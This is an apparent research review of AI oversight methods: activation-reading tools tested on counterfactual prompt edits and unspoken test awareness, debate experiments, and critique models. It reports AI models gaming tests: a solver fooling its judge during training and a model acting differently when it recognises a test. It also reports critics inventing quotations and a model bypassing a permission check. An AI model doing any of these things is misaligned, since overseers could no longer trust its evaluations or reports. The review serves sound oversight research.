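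In the other, Gemma turned a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" into a story about secret charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" stopped this. But the autoencoder's description at the word "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and Opus lowered its estimate from 34% to 20%, further from the truth.

In both cases, Opus treated the absence of a cause from the description as evidence that the edit wouldn't matter. More generally, more than four-fifths of the verdicts that changed after Opus used the autoencoder moved towards "no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one, leaving overall accuracy about two points lower. The AUROC hardly changed, because it depends only on how the predictor ranks the claims.

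The lack of a stated cause in a description was weak evidence because the descriptions almost never included one. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcripts raised this to only 1.2%. Vaguer clues were common but, as described earlier, added almost nothing to the information the predictor already had from the transcript.

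The activations may not contain the link between cause and behaviour, in which case researchers would need to study the model's weights or circuits. Or the activations may contain the link but the tools fail to express it. Bazzani and Mossing have some evidence on this from testing whether their autoencoders could tell if a hint had misled a model. The autoencoders stopped improving at this after early training, even when the researchers added information from more layers and earlier tokens. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and cite the CHIVE result in support, though neither study rules out that a better tool could succeed.

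The benefit of a tool also depends on what the evaluator can infer from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify properties of a text's author, such as their native language. It usually did better with the autoencoder's descriptions than with the text itself, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better still. Auditors can therefore have a stronger model read the text instead of using a tool when they audit a small model, but they may not have a stronger one when they audit the most capable model available.

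Karvonen and colleagues found a similar dependence when they trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' self-explanations help predict their behaviour, but its tests covered classification of structured data, which has fewer possible causes than an open-ended conversation.

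### Can the tools at least suggest explanations?

Defenders of these tools can object that CHIVE tests the wrong skill. The predictor gets a hypothesis and only has to judge it, whereas an investigator often doesn't know where to start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural language autoencoders largely for coming up with hypotheses. Individual statements in the autoencoders' descriptions are unreliable, so the researchers look for recurring themes and then test the resulting hypotheses by other means.

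Karvonen and colleagues responded to this defence by having Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 guess the causes of the Russian replies and three other published cases. In one of those three, Claude ignored a calculator's wrong result and reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. The explanation from the autoencoder was that Claude had already worked out the sum and trusted its own answer. Both models put this explanation first in all ten attempts. In another case, Claude kept giving a wrong answer that contradicted its own working, because it had memorised the problem with that answer. Opus 4.1 put this explanation first in all ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in six. The last case was Claude's habit of choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. Opus 4.1 guessed this first in two attempts and Opus 4.5 in seven.

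The sample is only four cases, which Karvonen and colleagues chose after the causes were public. They also wrote the descriptions knowing the answers, so they may have unintentionally emphasised the relevant details. The tool seems to have supplied the idea in only two of the cases. In another, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected memorisation before they used the autoencoder. The remaining case, on poetry, repeated an earlier finding about another Claude model, and that finding may have been in the guessing models' training data.

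The test also doesn't count the cost of checking wrong guesses. Karvonen and colleagues expect a frontier model to find an approximately correct explanation for most odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, so a tool that ranked that explanation near the top would save work. The saving is small when a prompt edit can test a guess, since a whole CHIVE investigation costs only $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be more useful for scanning large numbers of transcripts for something odd, which their test didn't cover.

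Investigators can also get hypotheses by reading a model's reasoning. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues did this and then tested the hypotheses by editing the prompt, which they call "by far our most effective method" for verification. In one scenario, Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed this use to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, and also removing several other possible motives cut it to about 3%.

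This investigation also exposed a weakness in using single edits as the ground truth. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it noticeably lowered the disclosure rate once the researchers had removed several stronger motives. By CHIVE's standard, a claim that the country mattered would count as false, so a tool that correctly detected the country's influence would push the predictor towards an answer scored as wrong.

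### Did the model know it was being tested?

Prompt edits can't answer every question. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test gives false reassurance. Developers usually look for this by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions being tested, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, while the share of evaluations the model identified when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

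Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to directly measure the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. They applied an autoencoder to 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that it thought it was being tested. They had no way to check what it believed, so they made three changes that should have raised or lowered its suspicion.

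| What the researchers changed | How measured awareness responded | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of real coding sessions | Evaluations look different from real use |
| Activations steered towards or away from "this is a test" | Rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations | The tool may simply detect the added pattern |
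| Prompts rewritten to be more realistic | Fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise | The rewritten text looks less like a test |

In seven of the ten evaluations in the first row, the model never mentioned being tested, so the autoencoder detected something that the usual method missed. The results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not how often the model believed it was being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned being tested, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

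A person reading only the transcripts could also have distinguished evaluations from real use, or original prompts from realistic ones. The steering experiment is better in this respect because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers added the test-related pattern at every layer, including the one the autoencoder takes as input. The experiment therefore shows that the autoencoder can detect the idea of a test when it is present, but not that the idea was present without steering.

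A description can allow a close reconstruction of an activation and still be inaccurate, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) also argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions could pick out the true account of an activation. The true account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. A single claim, such as "the model suspects a test", could be false in an otherwise good description.

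### Asking the model afterwards

A simple alternative is to show the model the transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work too, but give two reasons to prefer the autoencoder. A model that looks back over a whole transcript may notice clues it missed while responding, and a deceptive model may lie.

The first reason makes the Institute's figures hard to interpret, since Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the evaluations only when asked. But an autoencoder's output can also reflect its own inferences rather than the model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely because the autoencoder processes one activation at a time, though they describe this as speculation. The second reason matters most for models that are hiding something. The comparison is still needed, because a tool adds little for an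 honest model if it detects no more than a follow-up question would.

Asking a model whether a transcript is an evaluation is a fairly strong baseline if researchers word the question well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify transcripts as evaluations or real use, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Using the same set of questions for every model, rather than the best set for each, lowered AUROC by up to 0.08. These scores measure how well a model can recognise an evaluation when asked, not whether it did so while responding.

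To label test awareness at the time of the response, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention this belief in its reasoning. The symbol depended on the model's belief, appearing in less than 1% of answers when the prompt included a statement that the conversation was not an evaluation.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC was 0.661 for the best linear probe, 0.632 for the best activation oracle setting, and 0.717 for the best version of the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into likely words. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many settings after seeing the results. Without the oracle's training, the same model reached 0.580 at its best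 setting, chosen the same way, so the training added only about 0.05. On one set of prompts, checking whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

The label itself misses some kinds of test recognition. The symbol appeared in nearly all answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Before the training, Qwen had more often suspected that someone was testing it when answering HarmBench requests than when answering the multiple-choice questions. It mostly just remarked that the multiple-choice questions looked like test questions. The tools therefore failed to detect a fairly simple kind of recognition, and the study can't show how well they would detect suspicion that someone is testing the model's safety, which matters more to auditors.

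### Can checkable cases stand in for uncheckable ones?

Karvonen and colleagues argue that researchers have little choice but to test tools on questions they can answer by other means. The tools are most needed where nothing else can check them, so nobody can measure their accuracy there. Researchers can at least choose test cases with known answers that also require explaining why a model did something unusual. Many CHIVE cases also depend on how a model interprets an ambiguous phrase, which activations might plausibly reveal. A tool's failure on these cases is a bad sign for harder ones.

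Karvonen and colleagues also caution that most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Anthropic uses the tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, to study behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more clearly than these simple behaviours. Investigators also tend to follow up unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE.

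Another difference is that system cards often make claims about what a model believed, not about what it would have done otherwise. For example, one said that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it thought the bypass illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and the tools gave no uplift on claims of that kind. They conclude that such claims should count only as "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

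Marks, who supervised the study, says in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the announcement, that CHIVE is a fair test and that it lowered his opinion of the tools' usefulness and reliability. But he had been more optimistic about cases where studying inputs and outputs is very difficult. For example, a model might refrain from killing someone because it recognises a test, and researchers would struggle to build a scenario realistic enough to find out. Or it might knowingly give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

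CHIVE can't rule out that the tools help in such cases. The answer is hard to check by other means, which is a reason to want a working tool but not evidence that existing tools work. The result from Donnelly and colleagues comes closer to Marks's first case, and it isn't encouraging.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is usually unclear how much the tool contributed. Developers could learn more from these cases with little extra work by giving the transcript to a capable model that doesn't have the tool and publishing its explanation alongside their own.

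## Does debate help a judge beyond what the judge could do alone?

Debate needs no access to a model's activations. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If so, a judge who can't answer a question alone can still work out which of two experts is defending the truth.

Most experiments compare debate with one or more of three other conditions. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can usually ask questions. An unaided judge gets only the question and the possible answers. A judge with full access sees all the evidence the experts have, so that judge's score is roughly the best a judge could reach. A few studies add a condition with quotations but no arguments, or double consultancy, in which the judge reads a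 separately written case for each answer.

| Debate compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Unaided judge | Everything the debaters supply, including plain facts |
| Consultancy | Hearing both sides, one of which is always right |
| Double consultancy | The debaters' responses to each other |
| Quotations alone | The arguments built around the evidence |
| Full access | What the debate failed to get across |

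### Judges who can't see the story

Much of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story but the judge can't, so researchers can study experts and non-experts without needing a debater that reasons better than the judge.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the story and one written argument for each answer. The arguments did not improve accuracy, and in a follow-up study a second turn made no difference. Giving judges snippets that someone had picked out of the story did help.

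In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story completely from the judges and held longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Julian Michael says in a talk about this work, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the team hired half of New York University's debate team. Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

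Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second model chose the most persuasive one.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

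Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both kinds of judge. But the unaided judges knew nothing about the story, while the debaters could quote from it, using a tool that marked each quotation as genuine. If the question is why a character left her ship, a judge who reads the sentence in which she explains her reasons will probably get it right, whoever supplied it. Any method that shows judges the right quotations should therefore make them more accurate than unaided judges, with or without an opposing debater. Even consultants, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, raised human accuracy by 18 points.

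### The same quotations without the arguments

Researchers could find out what the arguments add by running a debate, deleting everything except the quotations, and showing those to a second group of judges. Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo judged a version where the experts could only quote, a version where they could only argue, and the usual version with both.

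The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because free text made it easier for the expert with the wrong answer to be persuasive. The researchers kept the combined version for their main experiments because it is more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

On this test, then, the arguments had negative uplift over the quotations. Competition may still have helped, because two opponents chose the quotations and each had a reason to find the best evidence for its own side. Measuring that benefit separately would require another condition in which a neutral helper or a search tool picks the passages. The experts also knew they could only quote, so they may have chosen different passages than in ordinary debates. The judge was a language model that is now old, and people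 may need an argument to see why a sentence matters.

The judges' mistakes also suggest that evidence mattered most. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, mostly by choosing poor quotations. When they got a consultancy wrong, it was usually because they had failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same pattern in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where the consultant caused many errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

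### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Consultancy looks like a fairer baseline than the unaided judge, since the consultant can also quote the story. But its score depends heavily on how trusting the judge is:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (trust in a truthful consultant − trust in a lying one)

Here trust is how often the judge accepts the consultant's answer. A judge who accepts 90% of answers, true or false, is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. GPT-4-Turbo accepted the strongest consultants' answers 80% to 92% of the time, and its 54% accuracy means it accepted true answers only 8 percentage points more often than false ones. For the human judges, the difference was 56 percentage points.

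In a debate, someone always argues for the right answer, while in consultancy the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that better results from debate than from consultancy may therefore show little more than the benefit of hearing both sides.

The same problem affects one of the best-known results in favour of debate. Khan and colleagues found that making the experts more persuasive made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. The drop in consultancy is partly built into the design, because a consultant persuasive enough to win every time would reduce any judge to 50% accuracy. The gain in debates is more encouraging, because it suggests that persuasive skill helps the debater with the right answer more than it helps the opponent.

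One alternative is open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. This baseline is harder to beat and closer to ordinary chatbot use, but, as described earlier, a judge can score well just by deferring to a mostly honest AI.

### Two cases without an exchange

Researchers at New York University tested whether the debaters' interaction caused the trend. They created 16 debaters of different skill levels from two open models, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, by varying the training data and how many drafts of a speech were written before the best was chosen. One version had also trained on pairs of better and worse speeches. All of them answered questions about stories that were hidden from the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained to imitate human judges.

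Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, as the theory predicts. But the trend was nearly identical in double consultancy, where the judge compared two cases side by side, each from a speaker trained to convince a judge who would hear nobody else. Overall accuracy was also about the same in debate and double consultancy (p = 0.38). Debate did significantly better than having the judge read the two cases separately and averaging the scores. So comparing the cases side by side helped, but there was no sign that training the speakers as opponents did.

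These debates lasted only one round, so neither side could reply to the other. The researchers concluded that any benefit from interaction would have to appear in longer debates or with more capable models. Khan and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that longer debates alone would help. When they varied the number of rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell noticeably after that.

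In the New York study, however, the judge had learned not to favour whatever the consultant claimed, and its accuracy did not fall as the consultants became more skilled. Some of consultancy's poor record therefore comes from judges believing the consultant too readily, which training can partly correct.

### When the judge sees everything

If debate helps only by passing on hidden evidence, the benefit should disappear when the judge can see that evidence too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by adding mathematics, coding, logic and image questions to the usual story questions, using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat direct answering when the story was hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as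 the debaters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines that harder case with newer models and a better baseline. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic can agree or disagree with it. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an answer it would reject. The judge sees the full problem and the solution in both conditions.

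The table gives gains in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
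| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was more accurate than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims, so they met both conditions mentioned earlier. The other two met neither, so we can't tell from these five pairings which condition mattered more.

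*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of each outcome. In one problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program failed to rule out some impossible totals. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that a tree with three points has a total of at least 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, the judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

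In the other example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks, and in the row for zero it cited a special case that did not exist in the code. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. The benefit therefore came from something closer to a single critique than to a debate. More advocacy alone was not enough, since a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming tasks.

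The gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen gain on programming fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the consultancy score rose while the debate score hardly changed. About half of the original gain came from a prompt that had lowered the consultancy score.

The critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts are a stronger baseline than the judge alone. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of those verdicts, so a laboratory that trusted its critic could skip the judge and lose little accuracy. A judge is still worth keeping because the critic might be dishonest, but this study let critics take whichever side they thought was right, so it did not test whether judges can resist a dishonest one.

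### Scoring honesty instead of accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed the agent score difference to avoid these problems with baselines. It measures how much more a judge believes an AI when the AI argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. It makes no assumption about how often the AI lies. It also allows a direct comparison with the unaided judge, since an AI facing that judge would do best by defending whatever the judge already believes.

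For their experiment, they used a version of the score based on squared errors instead of logarithms, which simplifies to

agent score difference = 2 × (belief in the truthful AI − belief in the lying AI)

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, answered 100 school math problems with help from stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The highest possible score is 2.

| Condition | Agent score difference | Difference in belief (points) |
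|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 |

Debate beat consultancy by at least 50 points of belief, but it beat the unaided judge by only 6 to 10. Consultancy did far worse than no help, and much worse than a single argument that the judge could not question, so letting this judge ask questions seems to have made it easier to mislead. As with Khan and colleagues' story questions, most of debate's apparent advantage depends on which baseline a researcher reports.

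The score depends on researchers prompting a model to argue for the false answer, and current models may lie less skilfully on request than a model with its own reasons to deceive. The experiment was also a small demonstration with one judge, and a larger experiment might not reproduce the gap between debate and the unaided judge.

### Recent studies with human judges

Results since 2025 are more favourable to debate when the judges are people than when they are AI models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Accuracy rose by 6.9% after debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. People who began with mainstream beliefs benefited most, but debate also moved sceptics towards the accurate answer. The paper reports that debate had an advantage of 4% to 10% over consultancy across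 claims about COVID-19 and climate change. AI judges given human-like personas were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the people.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, human judges' accuracy rose 16 points after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. Their final accuracy differed by only about nine points, at 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, and people who are guessing tend to score closer to 50% when asked again. Nine points is therefore a safer estimate of debate's advantage over consultancy than the difference between the two changes in accuracy.

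The researchers also combined the verdicts of several human judges. With each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

The five large commercial models tested as judges were right 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate, so they had little room to improve. Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Limited room to improve can't explain the results for the three small open models, which all became less accurate after debate. Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

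Both studies compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and colleagues used the more demanding baseline of simply trusting the AI. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. The researchers told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, much as in double consultancy.

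This gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong. Oversight matters most in those cases, but they made up only a quarter of the questions, so a method would raise overall accuracy only if its gain on them was more than three times any loss on the rest. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their own research online, even when the answers were wrong.

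Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chatting with a model had outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its success is weak evidence of whether they could catch a more knowledgeable model's mistakes.

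Having an opponent doesn't remove judges' biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. When one side presented its case in a way designed to exploit a bias, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was right. The researchers used only slanted debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average effect of slanted presentation is probably smaller. No participant read only one side's case, so the study can't show whether having an opponent reduces these biases.

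### Debate as a training method

Defenders of debate can reply that it is meant mainly for training, a use most of these experiments don't test. An AI that expects an opponent to expose its errors should learn to make fewer of them, and an experiment with fixed models can't measure that. Defenders can also argue that the debaters have been too weak. Many were mediocre at choosing evidence, and debate should matter more when the AI knows far more than its judge.

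The best evidence for this defence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge saw only the solution in the baseline, but in debate it also read an objection from a critic, a copy of the same model. The judge cast eight votes on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction of votes that approved the solution, and the critic's was the fraction that did not.

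Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks that imitated the judge or the critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline scored 72.6% and a model trained on the correct answers scored 77.3%, so training with a critic recovered 45% of the performance gap between them.

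The stability matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because developers who lack an answer key can't tell when a model has started to fool its judge and so won't know when to stop training. A one-off comparison of verdicts, like those in the studies above, would not have shown this benefit.

Extra text alone probably didn't produce the gain, since in early trials a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to the baseline or worse. Slower training might explain part of the gain. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the fairest comparison is with a baseline slowed by the same amount.

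The critics did not become especially honest, either. Without a word limit, they won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. With a limit, they pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With a deliberately weakened judge, they invented quotations. Adding a rebuttal from the solver helped in that case but made no difference with the ordinary judge.

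Two related studies are less encouraging. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training improved accuracy on an easier set of mathematics problems, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the most successful of many attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against the solver added little.

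To test the defence directly, researchers would train one group of models through debate and another through double consultancy, with the same judge, computing budget and amount of text. If the exchange matters, the debate group should be more accurate, and its lead should grow as the models become more capable. The researchers would also need solvers with a learned tendency to deceive. The 2026 experiment only prompted its solvers to give wrong answers, and ordinary training soon overrode the prompt.

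Mathematics also suits debate unusually well because a judge can check an objection step by step. Debate's supporters most want to use it for research plans and other work with no answer key. Researchers could approximate such work with forecasts or experimental designs whose results become known only after training, then score the trained models on those results instead of the judge's verdicts.

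## Do critique models help people find errors?

In the debates that helped AI judges most, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. A critique model produces such a message without a debate. It usually attaches each comment to the relevant passage, and a person then decides which comments are right.

### Why a study needs three conditions

A critique model can also find errors by itself, so researchers need to test the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 60 of 100 programs correctly, and the model judges 80 correctly. After reading the model's critiques, the reviewer overturns 10 of its 80 correct verdicts and fixes 5 of its 20 wrong ones. Together they get 75 right, which is 15 more than the reviewer alone but 5 fewer than the model alone.

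team − model = wrong verdicts corrected − right verdicts overturned = 5 − 10 = −5

A study without the model-alone condition would report only the 15-point gain. The problem gets worse as models improve, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct verdicts to overturn. If the model judged 95 of 100 programs correctly, a reviewer who overturned a tenth of those correct verdicts would introduce nine or ten errors and could correct at most five.

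### The first experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long texts. With assistance, reviewers also saw eight critiques from a model trained on human-written critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to spot. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without, and the critiques hardly changed how long reviewers took.

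The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted reviewers. But the assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms. They made 0.96 valid ones per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted reviewers, which implies that they also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 compared with 0.23.

The experiment did not test the model alone. Most criticisms in the assisted condition came from the model, and reviewers edited only 15% of the model's criticisms they used. The model's eight critiques might have caught the hidden flaws just as often without a reviewer.

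*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) did include all three conditions, but its participants used an ordinary chat assistant instead of a critique model. Some answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from school to professional level. Others answered QuALITY questions about a story, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story.

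| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. On MMLU, they scored 18 points higher than the model when it answered directly, but only 10 points higher when it used its best reasoning.

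The sample was small, and the researchers excluded one of the five participants on each task for doing too well alone. The two excluded participants scored 84% and 89% without help, higher than the average for people with the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. That feedback wouldn't be available to people supervising a model on questions that people can't answer.

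### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a purpose-built critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT. To train it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly. When reviewing a program, the system generates 28 critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

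predicted rating + k × number of passages criticised

Raising k produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

The main test with people used code with errors that ChatGPT had made on its own. Contractors either wrote a critique from scratch or started from CriticGPT's and deleted, edited or added comments. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who had written them.

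| Author of the critique | Preferred to person alone | Serious problems covered | Invented problems and quibbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | More | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

Critiques from people working with CriticGPT were not preferred overall to critiques from CriticGPT alone. But the people removed some of CriticGPT's false claims, and the teams balanced coverage against false claims better than CriticGPT alone did at any length setting. Whether that is an improvement over the model alone depends on how much false alarms matter.

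Better critiques don't always lead to better verdicts. In a separate test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a difficult competition problem, and critiques from an early critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because it got only one attempt at each critique, while finding such hard-to-judge programs took many attempts.

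### When people and AI beat the better of the two

The largest body of evidence on combining people with AI comes from outside alignment research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, combinations beat people alone by 0.64, but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

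The result depended heavily on which of the two was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
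| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. That is a bad sign for oversight, which is supposed to work when the AI is more capable than the person overseeing it.

Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks where people created something, though this gain could be due to chance. Reviewing mostly involves choosing, while writing a critique is partly creative. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI made no significant difference.

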